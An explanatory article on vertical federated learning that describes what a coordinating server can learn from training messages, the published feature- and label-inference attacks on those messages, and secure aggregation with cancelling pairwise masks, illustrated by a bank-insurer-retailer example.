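# Secure aggregation and trusted execution environments in vertical federated learning

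## Vertical federated training and what the coordinating server receives

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with whoever collected it. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*, date the idea to 2016, when Google proposed it for millions of mobile phones coordinated by a central server. Companies have since applied it to cases where a few organisations hold different data about the same people. This is called vertical federated learning. In a typical case from *PBM-VFL* (2025), a bank with transaction data, a hospital with medical records and an insurance company with accident reports want one model that predicts credit scores for the customers they share.

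In vertical federated training, each party keeps its own columns of the data. The parties still have to exchange numbers computed from those columns, usually through a coordinating server, and these numbers can expose sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis or an income, that should stay with the party that holds them. Two techniques limit what the server can see. Secure aggregation lets it compute a total without seeing the numbers that go into the total. Trusted execution environments run its work inside a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator should be unable to read. Judging either technique requires knowing what the server would receive without it.

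### Rows and columns

*Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards institute NIST, explains two ways of dividing a single large table of data. In horizontal partitioning, each party holds different rows, as when several banks each hold complete transaction records for their own customers. In vertical partitioning, each party holds different columns, as when a bank holds transactions and a credit agency holds credit ratings for the same customers. Parties with different rows can each train a model alone and combine the results afterwards, but parties with different columns generally cannot.

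The reason shows up in the gradient, the quantity that tells a training algorithm which way to adjust each weight. Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2021), in *FedV*, write it out for two parties, A and B, that fit a linear model with squared error. The part of the gradient that party A needs for its own weights is

$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - x_{i,A}\,w_A - x_{i,B}\,w_B\right)x_{i,A}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for record $i$, $x_{i,A}$ and $x_{i,B}$ are the two parties' columns for that record, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their weights. The bracket is the model's error on record $i$. It contains $x_{i,B}\,w_B$, which only B can compute. One figure from B for the whole dataset won't do, because A has to multiply each record's error by that same record's columns before adding anything up. B can't do the multiplication on A's behalf either, since it lacks A's columns. So something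 about every single record has to pass from one side to the other, or from both to a third party.

In column-split training, a participant sends one row of numbers per person. In row-split training, it sends model parameters or gradients already summed over all its records, and the message size depends on the size of the model. Qiu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, trained on records from a Portuguese bank in batches of 256. Two of their simulated parties held only a customer's default status and balance, encoded as three numbers, and their local models turned these into 64 numbers per customer. Each of these parties therefore sent 16,384 numbers in every training step.

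Row-split updates can also expose training data. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), reproduces training images that researchers recovered from them. But a column-split message already refers to one identifiable row, and the parties keep exchanging messages after training ends. Liu and colleagues note that each participant in row-split learning ends up with the whole model and can use it alone, whereas the owners of different columns each keep a fragment and have to cooperate again for every prediction.

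### Who holds which part

The label party, which most papers call the active party, holds the outcome the model should predict and usually some columns as well. The other parties, called feature parties or passive parties, hold columns but not the outcome. Each party runs a local model on its own columns to produce an embedding, a list of numbers, for each record. A top model combines the embeddings into a prediction.

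Papers differ on where the top model sits. Liu and colleagues treat it as typical for the label party to own the top model and act as the server. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, allow for either the label party or a separate server that everyone trusts. Xu and colleagues use a separate aggregator, and so do Qiu and colleagues, whose label party also sends it the true labels. Qiu and colleagues assume this is safe because a label without a record ID reveals nothing sensitive, but that holds only while the server can't link rows to people.

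### Matching the records

Before training, the parties must find the people they have in common and put their rows in the same order. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2023) rejects doing this by comparing hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from IDs such as phone numbers, because the party that receives the hashes can recover the other's whole list by brute-force search.

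The usual remedy is private set intersection, a family of protocols that reveal which IDs two lists share and hide the rest. Yang and colleagues describe a version built on RSA signatures. Suppose a bank and an insurer run it:

1. Both hash their IDs. The bank creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the insurer.
2. The insurer blinds its hashed IDs with random numbers and sends them over.
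3. The bank signs the blinded codes, which it cannot read, signs its own hashed IDs too, and returns both sets.
4. The insurer strips out its random numbers, which leaves ordinary signatures, and compares the two sets. Signatures that appear in both belong to shared customers.

Guessing no longer helps the insurer, because it cannot produce the bank's signature for an ID it has made up.

The overlap itself stays visible, so each party learns which of its people also appear in the other's records. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) object to this in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, because a hospital may have no right to disclose that about its patients. When more than two parties match in successive pairs, the intermediate overlaps leak as well, according to *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024). A bank and an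 insurer that match first would learn which customers they share, including those with no connection to the third party.

Sun and colleagues train on the union of the two lists instead. Each party learns only the sizes of the lists and of their overlap. For people not on its own list, a feature party copies the columns of a random real customer, and the label party enters a 0. The zeros are tolerable when most true labels are 0, as in the two advertising datasets they used, where 25% and 17% of records were positive. Liu and colleagues note that the method is limited to such imbalanced yes/no problems and requires extra computation. *IDCloak* (2025) leaves the joined table in secret shares, pieces that mean nothing until the parties combine them, so nobody sees which IDs matched. Ordinary matching is still the usual assumption. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated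 Learning* calls the matching protocols that training systems rely on "leaky", because training needs the contents of the matching rows and not just a count.

Matching gives the server an agreed order of records. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* that all the parties know the order of the dataset after matching, so row 17 is the same customer at every party and in every later message. Whether the server also knows who the customer is depends on the design. In Xu and colleagues' FedV, the server does the matching itself, using codes that the parties derive from identifiers such as names and dates of birth. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the server only forwards record IDs, which the label party has encrypted so that a feature party can read only the ones in its own data. Where the label party is the server, it already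 has the names.

### One training step

Let party $k$ hold the columns $x_{i,k}$ for record $i$ and run a local model $G_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$. The label party picks a batch of $B$ records. Each party computes its embeddings and sends them to the server, which feeds them to the top model $F$ with parameters $\psi$:

$$h_{i,k} = G_k(x_{i,k};\,\theta_k) \qquad\qquad \hat y_i = F(h_{i,1},\dots,h_{i,K};\,\psi)$$

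This is the forward pass. The server then compares each prediction $\hat y_i$ with the true label $y_i$ and averages the penalties into a loss:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L(\hat y_i,\, y_i)$$

Now the calculation runs backwards. The server works out how the loss would change with the top model's parameters and adjusts them. It also works out how the loss would change with each embedding, and returns those gradients to the party that sent the embedding. The party finishes the job with the chain rule:

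$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{i,k}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The server sends the factor $\partial \ell/\partial h_{i,k}$. Only the party can compute $\partial h_{i,k}/\partial \theta_k$, because this requires its columns and local model. The party then takes a gradient descent step, $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\partial \ell/\partial \theta_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the next batch begins.

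The top model can be a neural network trained with the rest, or a fixed function with no trainable parameters. How it combines the parties' embeddings matters a good deal for privacy. In the design of Jin and colleagues, the server concatenates the embeddings, so it uses each party's values separately. In the design of Qiu and colleagues, the server first adds them, so it needs only their sum.

### A bank, an insurer and a retailer

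Logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, is the simplest case of adding embeddings. Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will fall behind on a loan. The bank is the label party because it knows who did (1) and who didn't (0). An insurer and a retailer are the feature parties, and a separate server coordinates the training and receives the labels from the bank. Each local model multiplies the party's columns by weights and adds up the products, so each embedding is a single number, the party's contribution to the score.

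For one customer the bank's contribution is 0.2, the insurer's 0.5 and the retailer's 0.1. The insurer has just one column here, a yes/no diagnosis stored as 1 or 0, and its current weight is 0.5. This customer has the diagnosis, so the contribution is 0.5 × 1. The server adds the three and applies the sigmoid, a fixed function that turns any number into a probability:

$$z = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

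The customer did fall behind, so the true label is 1. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for this model, the gradient with respect to the total is the prediction minus the label, 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. We call this gradient the error. Because the total is a sum of the contributions, the gradient with respect to each contribution is also −0.31, and the server returns this number to all three parties.

The insurer multiplies the error, −0.31, by the customer's value in its own column, 1, to get a gradient of −0.31. If this customer were the whole batch and the learning rate were 0.1, the weight on the diagnosis would rise from 0.5 to 0.531. For an otherwise identical customer without the diagnosis, the insurer would have sent 0, so the total would have been 0.3, the prediction 0.57 and the error −0.43. The insurer's gradient would then have been −0.43 × 0 = 0, and its weight would not have changed.

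After the step, with no protection at all, the server holds the following.

| Item | This customer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Row number, the same in every message | 17, say | the matching |
| Bank's contribution | 0.2 | the bank |
| Insurer's contribution | 0.5 | the insurer |
| Retailer's contribution | 0.1 | the retailer |
| True label | 1 | the bank |
| Total | 0.8 | the server's own sum |
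| Prediction | 0.69 | the sigmoid |
| Error, which it returns to the parties | −0.31 | prediction minus label |

The coordinating server receives a line like this for every customer in the batch, and a new one each time that customer appears again in training. If the top model had trainable parameters, the server would hold those too.

The table shows neither the diagnosis nor the insurer's weight. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that someone with no prior knowledge of the data cannot exactly recover a party's columns from unprotected messages. That condition matters because, within any one batch, the insurer sends only two values, 0 for customers without the diagnosis and 0.5 for customers with it. Its messages therefore sort the customers into the right two groups, even for someone who doesn't know what the groups mean. The server didn't need this detail, because the prediction and the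 error depend only on 0.8.

### Semi-honest, malicious and colluding participants

Any claim that a system protects the insurer's value of 0.5 needs a threat model, which describes the attackers the system is meant to withstand. Yang and colleagues define theirs by whether attackers follow the protocol and whether they cooperate with each other.

A semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, participant follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn as much as possible from what it receives. The server in the example would be semi-honest if it added and returned the right numbers but kept the table and studied it. A malicious participant departs from the protocol to extract data or damage the model, for instance by sending back a false gradient. Participants collude when they pool what they have seen.

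Most published protocols protect only against semi-honest participants who do not collude, including 26 of the 32 protocols for linear models that Yang and colleagues tabulate. Xu and colleagues defend the assumption about the server by noting that large companies often run it, and that tampering with the protocol there would be hard to hide. Jin and colleagues point to the legal and reputational consequences of cheating. Both arguments are reasonable for companies, but they apply poorly to an intruder who takes control of the server and has no reputation to lose.

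Assumptions about collusion vary more. FedV tolerates dishonest parties colluding with each other, up to all but one of the parties, provided none colludes with the server. Qiu and colleagues claim that their masking, which hides each contribution under random numbers, stays secure even if the server colludes with feature parties. *VAFL* (2026) analyses coalitions of parties with and without the coordinating agent and its secret key, but does not consider active cheating.

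Even a server that sees only the total, 0.8, can work out the insurer's exact contribution if the bank and the retailer both tell it theirs, since 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Any system that reveals an exact sum has this weakness, however good its cryptography.

### Input privacy and output privacy

CDEI defines input privacy as keeping an attacker from learning anything about the inputs to the calculation, which in federated learning are the messages that participants send during training. It defines output privacy as keeping an attacker from learning about the training data from the trained model. Revealing the insurer's 0.5 is a failure of input privacy.

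Liu and colleagues grade protocols by how much they expose. At the basic level, each party keeps its raw data and model local but sends messages in readable form, as in the example. The standard level protects the messages, usually with encryption, though each party can still read its own gradients for a whole batch. The enhanced level hides everything except the finished models. The strict level reveals only predictions, but the computation it requires limits how far it scales.

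Output privacy is easy to overlook in this setting because nobody publishes one complete model at the end, but the gradients returned to the parties are outputs too. The sign of the −0.31 that reaches the insurer reveals the bank's label, because the error is negative only when the true label is 1. Jin and colleagues therefore define output privacy as a condition on everything the servers release, including gradients, and conclude that unprotected training offers neither kind of privacy. They also say that methods that only encrypt the messages leave the released model open to attacks that test whether a given person was in the training data.

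The standard tool here is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. The limit is set by a number ε, and a smaller ε is stricter. In the example, one customer's record moved the insurer's weight by 0.031. Differential privacy caps such shifts and masks them with random noise, so that someone who sees the new weight can't tell with any confidence whether that customer took part. Hiding the contributions from the server doesn't reduce the shift, which is why NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* treats a system as complete only when it combines both kinds of protection.

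## What unprotected training messages reveal about private columns

Published attacks on vertical training target three kinds of information. Some recover a person's exact value, such as an income. Others infer a single attribute, usually a yes/no fact such as whether a customer has the diagnosis. A few learn only a property of a whole group, such as the share of customers with the diagnosis. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who works out the racial mix of a training set from a model built to recognise gender.

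The attacker is a label party or a separate server when the target is the feature parties' columns, and a feature party when the target is the labels.

The accuracy of any attack means little without a guessing baseline. If 5% of customers have a particular diagnosis, answering "no" for everyone is correct 95% of the time.

### Exact values from predictions

In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) study an attack by the party that holds the labels. This party knows its own columns and the trained model's weights, but not how the other party's data are distributed. The researchers assume that it receives only the finished predictions and that cryptography hides everything else.

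With logistic regression this can be enough for exact recovery. The prediction fixes the total score and the label party knows its own share of it, so the only unknowns left are the other party's columns. If there is one hidden column, only one value fits. A model with $c$ classes yields $c-1$ independent equations per record, so exact recovery is possible when

$$d \le c-1$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden columns. On a drive diagnosis dataset with 11 classes and 48 columns, the error was zero with 10 columns hidden. The loan model from the bank example has two classes, so it would expose one column. If the insurer were the bank's only partner, that column would be the diagnosis.

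Past this limit the label party has to estimate. Luo and colleagues scaled every column to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the inferred and true values. On bank marketing data with 40% of the columns hidden, the attack's error was 0.1216, about half the 0.2459 from random guessing. This comparison overstates the attack's strength because the spread of the random guesses adds to their error. Without that spread, the error is about 0.16 to 0.18, the same as guessing 0.5 every time. The attack's error is roughly a quarter to a third lower than that.

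When the researchers withheld the label party's own columns from the attack, the error rose to 0.1705, no better than always guessing 0.5. Most of the information therefore came from correlations between the two parties' columns. A bank that knows a customer's income can more easily infer the deposit that another company holds than something unrelated to income.

Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that a label party can recover a single private column perfectly without the exact weights, provided it knows the sign of each weight and sees enough predictions.

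*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives current results for this attack. The label party has full access to the joint model. At the mildest of three attack settings and with no defence, the attack's error was 0.062 on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 0.139 on the drive data and 0.229 on Adult Income. Rounding the predictions to one decimal place left the Adult error at 0.232. Differential privacy with ε = 0.5 raised it to 1.18, but the same noise reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points in a test at a stronger attack setting. The paper's own defence, which distorts the sizes of the prediction scores but keeps their order, raised the error to 5.5 with no loss of accuracy.

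The figure of 5.5 is hard to interpret because the study gives no guessing baseline. On any usual scaling of the columns, an attacker who ignored the predictions and always guessed a typical value would do much better. The attack has clearly failed, but the size of the number does not measure how well a customer is protected. The defence also depends on an honest coordinator, which sees the true scores before distorting them, and it weakens when someone repeatedly requests predictions for the same person. It protects feature parties from the label party but does nothing against a curious server.

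### Exact values from training messages

In *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the messages that parties exchange during training. They attacked FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, in which the parties encrypt their messages and a coordinator holds the key. Their attacker is the label party, working with the coordinator. They justify this assumption by noting that a participant usually runs the coordinator.

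The attack targets logistic regression. Each time a customer reappears in training, the weights have changed slightly, so the feature party's message gives a new equation about the same unchanged columns. Full recovery requires at least as many independent equations as private columns, and the researchers judged success by whether training produced that many.

Unprotected training messages let an attacker recover every private column in two of three datasets when the batch size was below 500. The attacker recovered all 10 private columns for 30,000 bank customers in the Credit data and all 9 in a dataset of vehicle silhouettes. The attack failed on breast cancer records with 20 private columns, which the researchers attributed to the dataset having many columns and few records. The equations either determine every private value or they don't, so guessing is not a useful comparison. Larger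 batches and a lower learning rate make the attack harder, but they also slow training.

Neural networks do not give the attacker such simple equations. Recent attacks on embeddings rely on outside knowledge instead, and the main question is how much they assume. *CausShield* (2026) describes the now standard set-up, in which the attacker is a label party that controls the top model, reads the embeddings and knows the design of the feature party's local model. It may also hold a separate dataset that resembles the private one and has every column filled in. In *BVFLMSP* (2026), the attacker is a semi-honest server with similar public data.

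Some of these conditions are becoming less necessary. According to *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a review of attacks on split learning (training in which a network is divided between a client and a server), newer attacks no longer require knowing the design of the client's model. Attackers have a harder time doing without a similar dataset. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a semi-honest server that uses one to build a stand-in for the client's model. Public photographs that resemble private ones are easy to find, but a bank would have more trouble finding complete insurance records for people like its own customers.

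Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, argue that this outside knowledge is essential. Suppose the local model is a single linear layer, so that the party with data $X$ and weights $W$ sends $H = XW$. For any rotation matrix $U$,

$$(XU)(U^{\top}W) = XW$$

The rotated data $XU$ and rotated weights produce exactly the same messages as the originals, and the researchers prove that this remains true at every step of ordinary gradient descent. A server without any information about the data cannot distinguish $X$ from $XU$, even if it sends back false gradients. The researchers also note that others had tested the leading attacks only on convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Those attacks failed on plain multilayer networks, which also suit tables of customer data.

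This is the best evidence against assuming that every embedding reveals the private data behind it, but the condition that the attacker has no prior knowledge is demanding. Luo and colleagues note that a label party may well know the names, types and value ranges of its partner's columns, because it needs them to justify the model. Even knowing that a column contains only 0 and 1 is prior knowledge, and it lets the attacker rule out most rotations, because they would turn the column into other numbers. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who needs only one attribute.

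### Why a diagnosis flag is the easiest column

An attacker can infer one attribute without rebuilding the row. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the attacker needs the true value of the attribute for some of the people in the data and a way to match those people to their embeddings. The rest is ordinary supervised learning, often with a yes/no target. The matching step in vertical training already puts everyone's rows in the same order, so the attacker needs little extra work to meet the second condition. A bank that knows which 50 of its customers have a particular diagnosis could meet the first.

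Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, tested a related case, in which a cloud server receives image embeddings and tries to infer a sensitive attribute. Their defence cut the attacker's performance by more than 20%, while the cloud model lost about 4% on its intended task. Because they studied prediction on images rather than joint training on tables, the result only suggests that a party can hide one attribute without ruining the model.

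An attacker can more easily infer a private column that has few possible values. The insurer's contributions are either 0 or 0.5, so an attacker who knows whether one customer has the diagnosis can tell which group has it. With a column of exact incomes, the attacker would have hundreds of different messages to decode, and knowing one customer's income would reveal little about the others.

Adding columns makes private values harder to infer, but the messages still leak information about them. Three yes/no columns can produce up to eight different contributions, and two customers with identical entries still produce identical messages within a batch. With larger embeddings the groups may overlap, but an attacker who knows the attribute for a few people can still look for differences between the groups.

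Weng and colleagues' second attack gives the clearest measurement. It targets boosted trees, a model built from many small decision trees, in which the feature party first sorts the values in each of its columns into ranges. The label party, acting alone, hides extra information in the encrypted gradients it sends. The paper calls this attacker semi-honest, even though it tampers with messages. With the most cautious settings on the Credit data, the label party correctly grouped 1,860 of the 30,000 customers by shared range in each of ten private columns, with no mistakes.

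To turn those ranges into values, the label party must already know the full records of a few people, and how many depends heavily on the column. The percentages below are the share of each column's ranges whose limits the label party identified.

| Ranges in the column | 5 known records | 40 known records | 320 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
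| 6 | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 33 | 11% | 56% | 100% |

Five records are enough for a yes/no column, while a column with 33 ranges takes hundreds.

The researchers also trained a replacement model on the stolen ranges and reported 81.23% accuracy, the same as with the real data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by their count 25,000 of the 30,000 customers are benign, so always answering "benign" would be 83% accurate.

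### Properties of a group

In the bank example, the contributions reveal group properties without any attack. If 13 of the 256 customers in a batch have a contribution of 0.5 and the rest have 0, about 5% of the batch has the diagnosis. The insurer might regard that share as a trade secret even if no customer's record was exposed.

The demonstrations Weng and colleagues cite come from row-split training, where gradient updates revealed whether the people in the data wore glasses, although the model was trained to predict age. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* notes that an attacker can do this while following the protocol, just by watching the updates. Column-split messages refer to individual rows, so they should reveal at least as much about the group.

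Statistics about the whole population also help an attacker infer individual values. One who knows that roughly 5% of customers have the diagnosis, and sees a large group and a small one, no longer needs a known customer to tell which group has it.

### Labels as a private column

Labels are sensitive columns too, since they may record a loan default or a test result. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by a feature party that knows the ratio of positive to negative labels, tested on about 45 million advertising records from Criteo. The researchers scored the attack by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive record ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

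Earlier attacks had inferred labels from the returned gradients with an AUC of almost 1.0. Sun and colleagues used only the embeddings that the feature party itself computes, and reached about 0.78. The embeddings carry label information because the local model was trained to predict the label. Two defences aimed at the gradients, adding noise to them and randomly flipping some labels, still left the AUC near 0.75. Encrypting the embeddings in transit would not help, because the attacker computes them. The attack's AUC never exceeded the joint model's own AUC on test data, so a weak model leaks less.

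More recent attacks need less prior knowledge. In *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the feature party has no labelled examples and doesn't know the label ratio. It knows only the type of task and the number of classes, and its own columns must fall into natural groups. On breast cancer records, it inferred 91.5% to 96.5% of diagnoses correctly. This is a large gain over always answering "benign", which would be right 63% of the time given the class counts Weng and colleagues report (357 benign and 212 malignant). The gain persisted when the attacker had only 6 of the 30 columns.

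On a loan dataset, the same attack was 81% to 94% accurate. Most borrowers in such data tend to repay, so without a majority-class baseline we can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from inference. With a single column, accuracy was 50.8%. On handwritten digits, where guessing is 10% accurate, the attack was 83% to 94% accurate.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, think that such results are largely an illusion. They argue that local models mostly learn to describe the data, while the top model learns the labels, so the attacks succeed only where the labels happen to match groups already visible in the data, as the ten digits in MNIST do. They tested five image datasets. Two attacks scored 86% and 94% on MNIST but only 19% and 30% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Guessing would score 10% on either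 dataset. When they replaced the labels with broader categories, the reported scores fell sharply.

Part of that fall comes from how they scored it. Broader categories are easier to guess, so they rescaled each result to make guessing always count as 10%. In one new task on MNIST, the label was whether a digit was odd or even. Guessing is right half the time, so a perfect attack scores only 20% after rescaling. The reported 17.0% and 18.7% therefore mean that 85% and 93% of labels were correct, about the same as before. On photographs of house numbers, one of the two attacks fell to the level of guessing. The explanation therefore seems right for some data, but the MNIST result gives no reassurance to a label party with a yes/no label.

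As a defence, they propose moving layers from the local models to the top model. On the house numbers, moving three layers lowered one attack's success rate from 73% to 20.5% and the other's from 84% to 65%, with no loss in the joint model's accuracy. On MNIST the stronger attack barely changed, from 96% to 94%. The researchers say the defence adds no overhead, which is true of computation. But Semenov and colleagues observe that private columns become easier to steal as the cut between the two models moves closer to the raw data. A party that protects its labels this way may therefore be exposing its partners' columns.

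## Secure aggregation with masks that cancel

Many attacks on a feature party's columns use that party's individual contribution for a record. Secure aggregation hides this contribution from a server that needs only the total, such as the 0.8 in the bank example. Each party adds random numbers, called masks, to its contribution before sending it. The parties choose masks that cancel when the server adds up all the messages.

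This rules out designs in which the server concatenates the embeddings. *FedVS* (Li, Yao and Liu, 2023) tested how the restriction affects accuracy by splitting pictures of clothing among 16 parties. Averaging was about as accurate as concatenating when every party answered on time.

A group at Google introduced the usual protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016). They designed it for phones that jointly train a model to predict the next word a person types, where one phone's update can reveal which words its owner used. The full version is *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). It credits the idea of masking in pairs to a scheme for smart meters that Ács and Castelluccia published in 2011, and compares its masks with those in dining cryptographers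 networks, a method of sending anonymous messages.

### A shared secret for every pair

Each pair of parties needs random numbers that both know and the server does not. The parties may have no direct connection to each other, so the server has to relay the messages that set this up. Diffie-Hellman key agreement makes this possible.

In a toy version, each party raises 5 to a secret power and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. The bank picks 9 and publishes 11. The insurer picks 3 and publishes 10. The bank then raises 10 to the power 9, the insurer raises 11 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 20 after dividing by 23. The server has seen 11 and 10, but to reach 20 it would have to work out one of the secrets. That is easy with numbers this small, but as far as anyone knows, it is infeasible on an ordinary computer when the keys are 256 bits long, as Bonawitz and colleagues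 assume. The two parties hash the shared number and use the output as their seed.

Each pair of parties has to agree on only one seed per batch. A pseudorandom generator expands the seed into as many numbers as the parties need for masks, and someone without the seed cannot tell these numbers from truly random ones. In the bank test of Qiu and colleagues, one seed per pair is enough to mask all 16,384 numbers that a party sends per step.

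The parties also fix an order among themselves. In each pair, the earlier party adds the mask and the later one subtracts it. Party $u$ therefore sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{v,u}) \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its contribution, $s_{u,v}$ is the seed it shares with party $v$, and PRG is the generator. When the server adds all the messages, every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the sum of the contributions remains.

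### Whole numbers that wrap around

The notation "mod $R$" means that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by $R$, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Without this step, a masked value could reveal something about the contribution. Suppose the insurer added a mask between 0 and 99 to its contribution and sent the plain sum. If the server received 104, it would know that the contribution was at least 5, because no mask is larger than 99. With $R = 100$, the insurer sends 4 instead, and each possible contribution gives 4 with exactly one mask.

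Wrapping works on whole numbers, so the parties first multiply each decimal by a fixed scale and round the result. If the scale is 10, a value of 0.2 becomes 2, and −0.3 becomes −3, which wraps to 97. The server then treats any total in the upper half of the range as negative. Li and colleagues handle negative numbers this way.

The range must be wide enough for the total, or the total itself wraps and comes out wrong. If $n$ parties each send whole numbers from 0 to $R_U - 1$, then

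$$R = n(R_U - 1) + 1$$

is the smallest safe choice. For three parties and $R = 100$, this allows values up to 33, or contributions up to 3.3 on a scale of 10.

Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Each party's value can be off by up to half a rounding step, so with three parties and one decimal place the total can be off by up to 0.15. Real systems round much more finely. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which covers training on brain recordings, uses $R = 2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. In the bank example, that would allow six decimal places and totals between about −2,147 and 2,147.

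Some systems also round at random. A scaled value of 2.4 becomes 2 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%. A single value may be further off than if it were rounded to the nearest integer, but the errors average out over many steps. Li and colleagues round their model weights this way, and their proof that training converges depends on it.

### The bank example with masks

In this example, the scaled contributions are 2, 5 and 1, and $R = 100$. The bank and the insurer have agreed on a mask of 45, the bank and the retailer on 80, and the insurer and the retailer on 17. The parties are ordered bank, insurer, retailer.

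| Party | Contribution | Masks | Before wrapping | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | +45, +80 | 127 | 27 |
| Insurer | 5 | −45, +17 | −23 | 77 |
| Retailer | 1 | −80, −17 | −96 | 4 |

The server adds 27, 77 and 4 to get 108, which wraps to 8. Dividing by the scale of 10 gives 0.8, the same total as before. The prediction is still 0.69 and the error −0.31, so the masks don't affect training.

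Every number needs a fresh mask. Suppose the insurer used the same masks, which sum to −28, for all the customers in a batch. It would send 77 for each customer with the diagnosis and 72 for each customer without it, so its messages would again separate the two groups. Zhang, Liao and Zhou (2023), in *AHSecAgg and TSKG*, also warn that each element of a message needs its own mask.

### Masks in vertical training

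Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for row-split training. Qiu and colleagues adapted it to vertical training, where the server needs a separate total for every customer in the batch.

1. Every party creates a key pair, and the server passes the public keys around. Each pair of parties derives its shared secret.
2. The label party chooses a batch and encrypts the record IDs, and the server forwards them.
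3. Each party masks its embeddings before sending them. The masks cancel in the sum, which the server feeds to the rest of the model.
4. Once the server has returned the error, each party masks the gradient for its own weights as well before sending it.

A feature party may not have data on every customer in the batch, but it still has to send a number for each row, because otherwise its masks would be missing from the sum. For the missing customers, it can send a masked 0. The server can't tell a masked 0 from any other masked number, so the message doesn't show whether the customer is on that party's list.

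The fourth step matters when several parties hold the same columns about different people, as two did in the bank test. Such parties need a common local model, and updating it means combining gradients that each would rather not show to the server. The insurer in the bank example may not need this step, since it could keep its gradient to itself.

The parties also replace their keys every $K$ rounds (five in the tests), so someone who stole a key could remove masks from at most $K$ rounds. Between renewals the generator has to keep producing new numbers, because restarting it from the same seed would repeat the masks.

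Renewing keys often is a burden when someone may drop out, because the parties must then also distribute backup copies of their keys. Zhang and colleagues reduce this work for groups whose members stay the same, such as a few companies. Each party distributes shares of one initial key at the start. For each later round, it derives a temporary key from the initial one with a threshold signature, which a large enough subset of a group can produce together. The others can derive matching backup shares from what they already hold, so nobody has to distribute shares again.

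### vFedSec and what masked numbers reveal

vFedSec, the design in *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023), applies masking to larger federations and arranges the parties in groups. Parties in one group hold the same columns about different people, as several regional insurers might, and different groups hold different columns. A customer's total then combines contributions from across the groups.

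Its privacy argument rests on a lemma that Bonawitz and colleagues had stated in 2017. Fix the parties' contributions $x_u$ and let every pair draw its mask at random from 0 to $R-1$. The masked messages then have exactly the same distribution as a list of random numbers $w_u$ that satisfies only one condition:

$$\sum_u w_u = \sum_u x_u \pmod R$$

In other words, a server that holds all the messages knows the total and nothing else about the contributions.

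In the bank example, the server has received 27, 77 and 4. It would have received the same three numbers if the bank's contribution had been 7, the insurer's had been 0 because the customer had no diagnosis, and the bank-insurer mask had been 40 instead of 45. The three masks can take a million equally likely combinations, and for any three contributions that total 8, exactly 100 of those combinations produce 27, 77 and 4. The messages therefore give the server no evidence for one such set of contributions over another. Contributions with a different total cannot produce these messages.

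Bonawitz and colleagues omit the general proof, noting that it follows by induction on the number of parties. With two parties, one sends $x_1 + p$ and the other $x_2 - p$. The first message is random because $p$ is random. The second is the total minus the first, so it reveals nothing beyond the total. A third party shares a new mask with each of the first two, which makes its message random as well. Once the server has that message, we can count the third party's masks as part of the first two parties' contributions, which leaves the two-party case. The same step works for each additional party.

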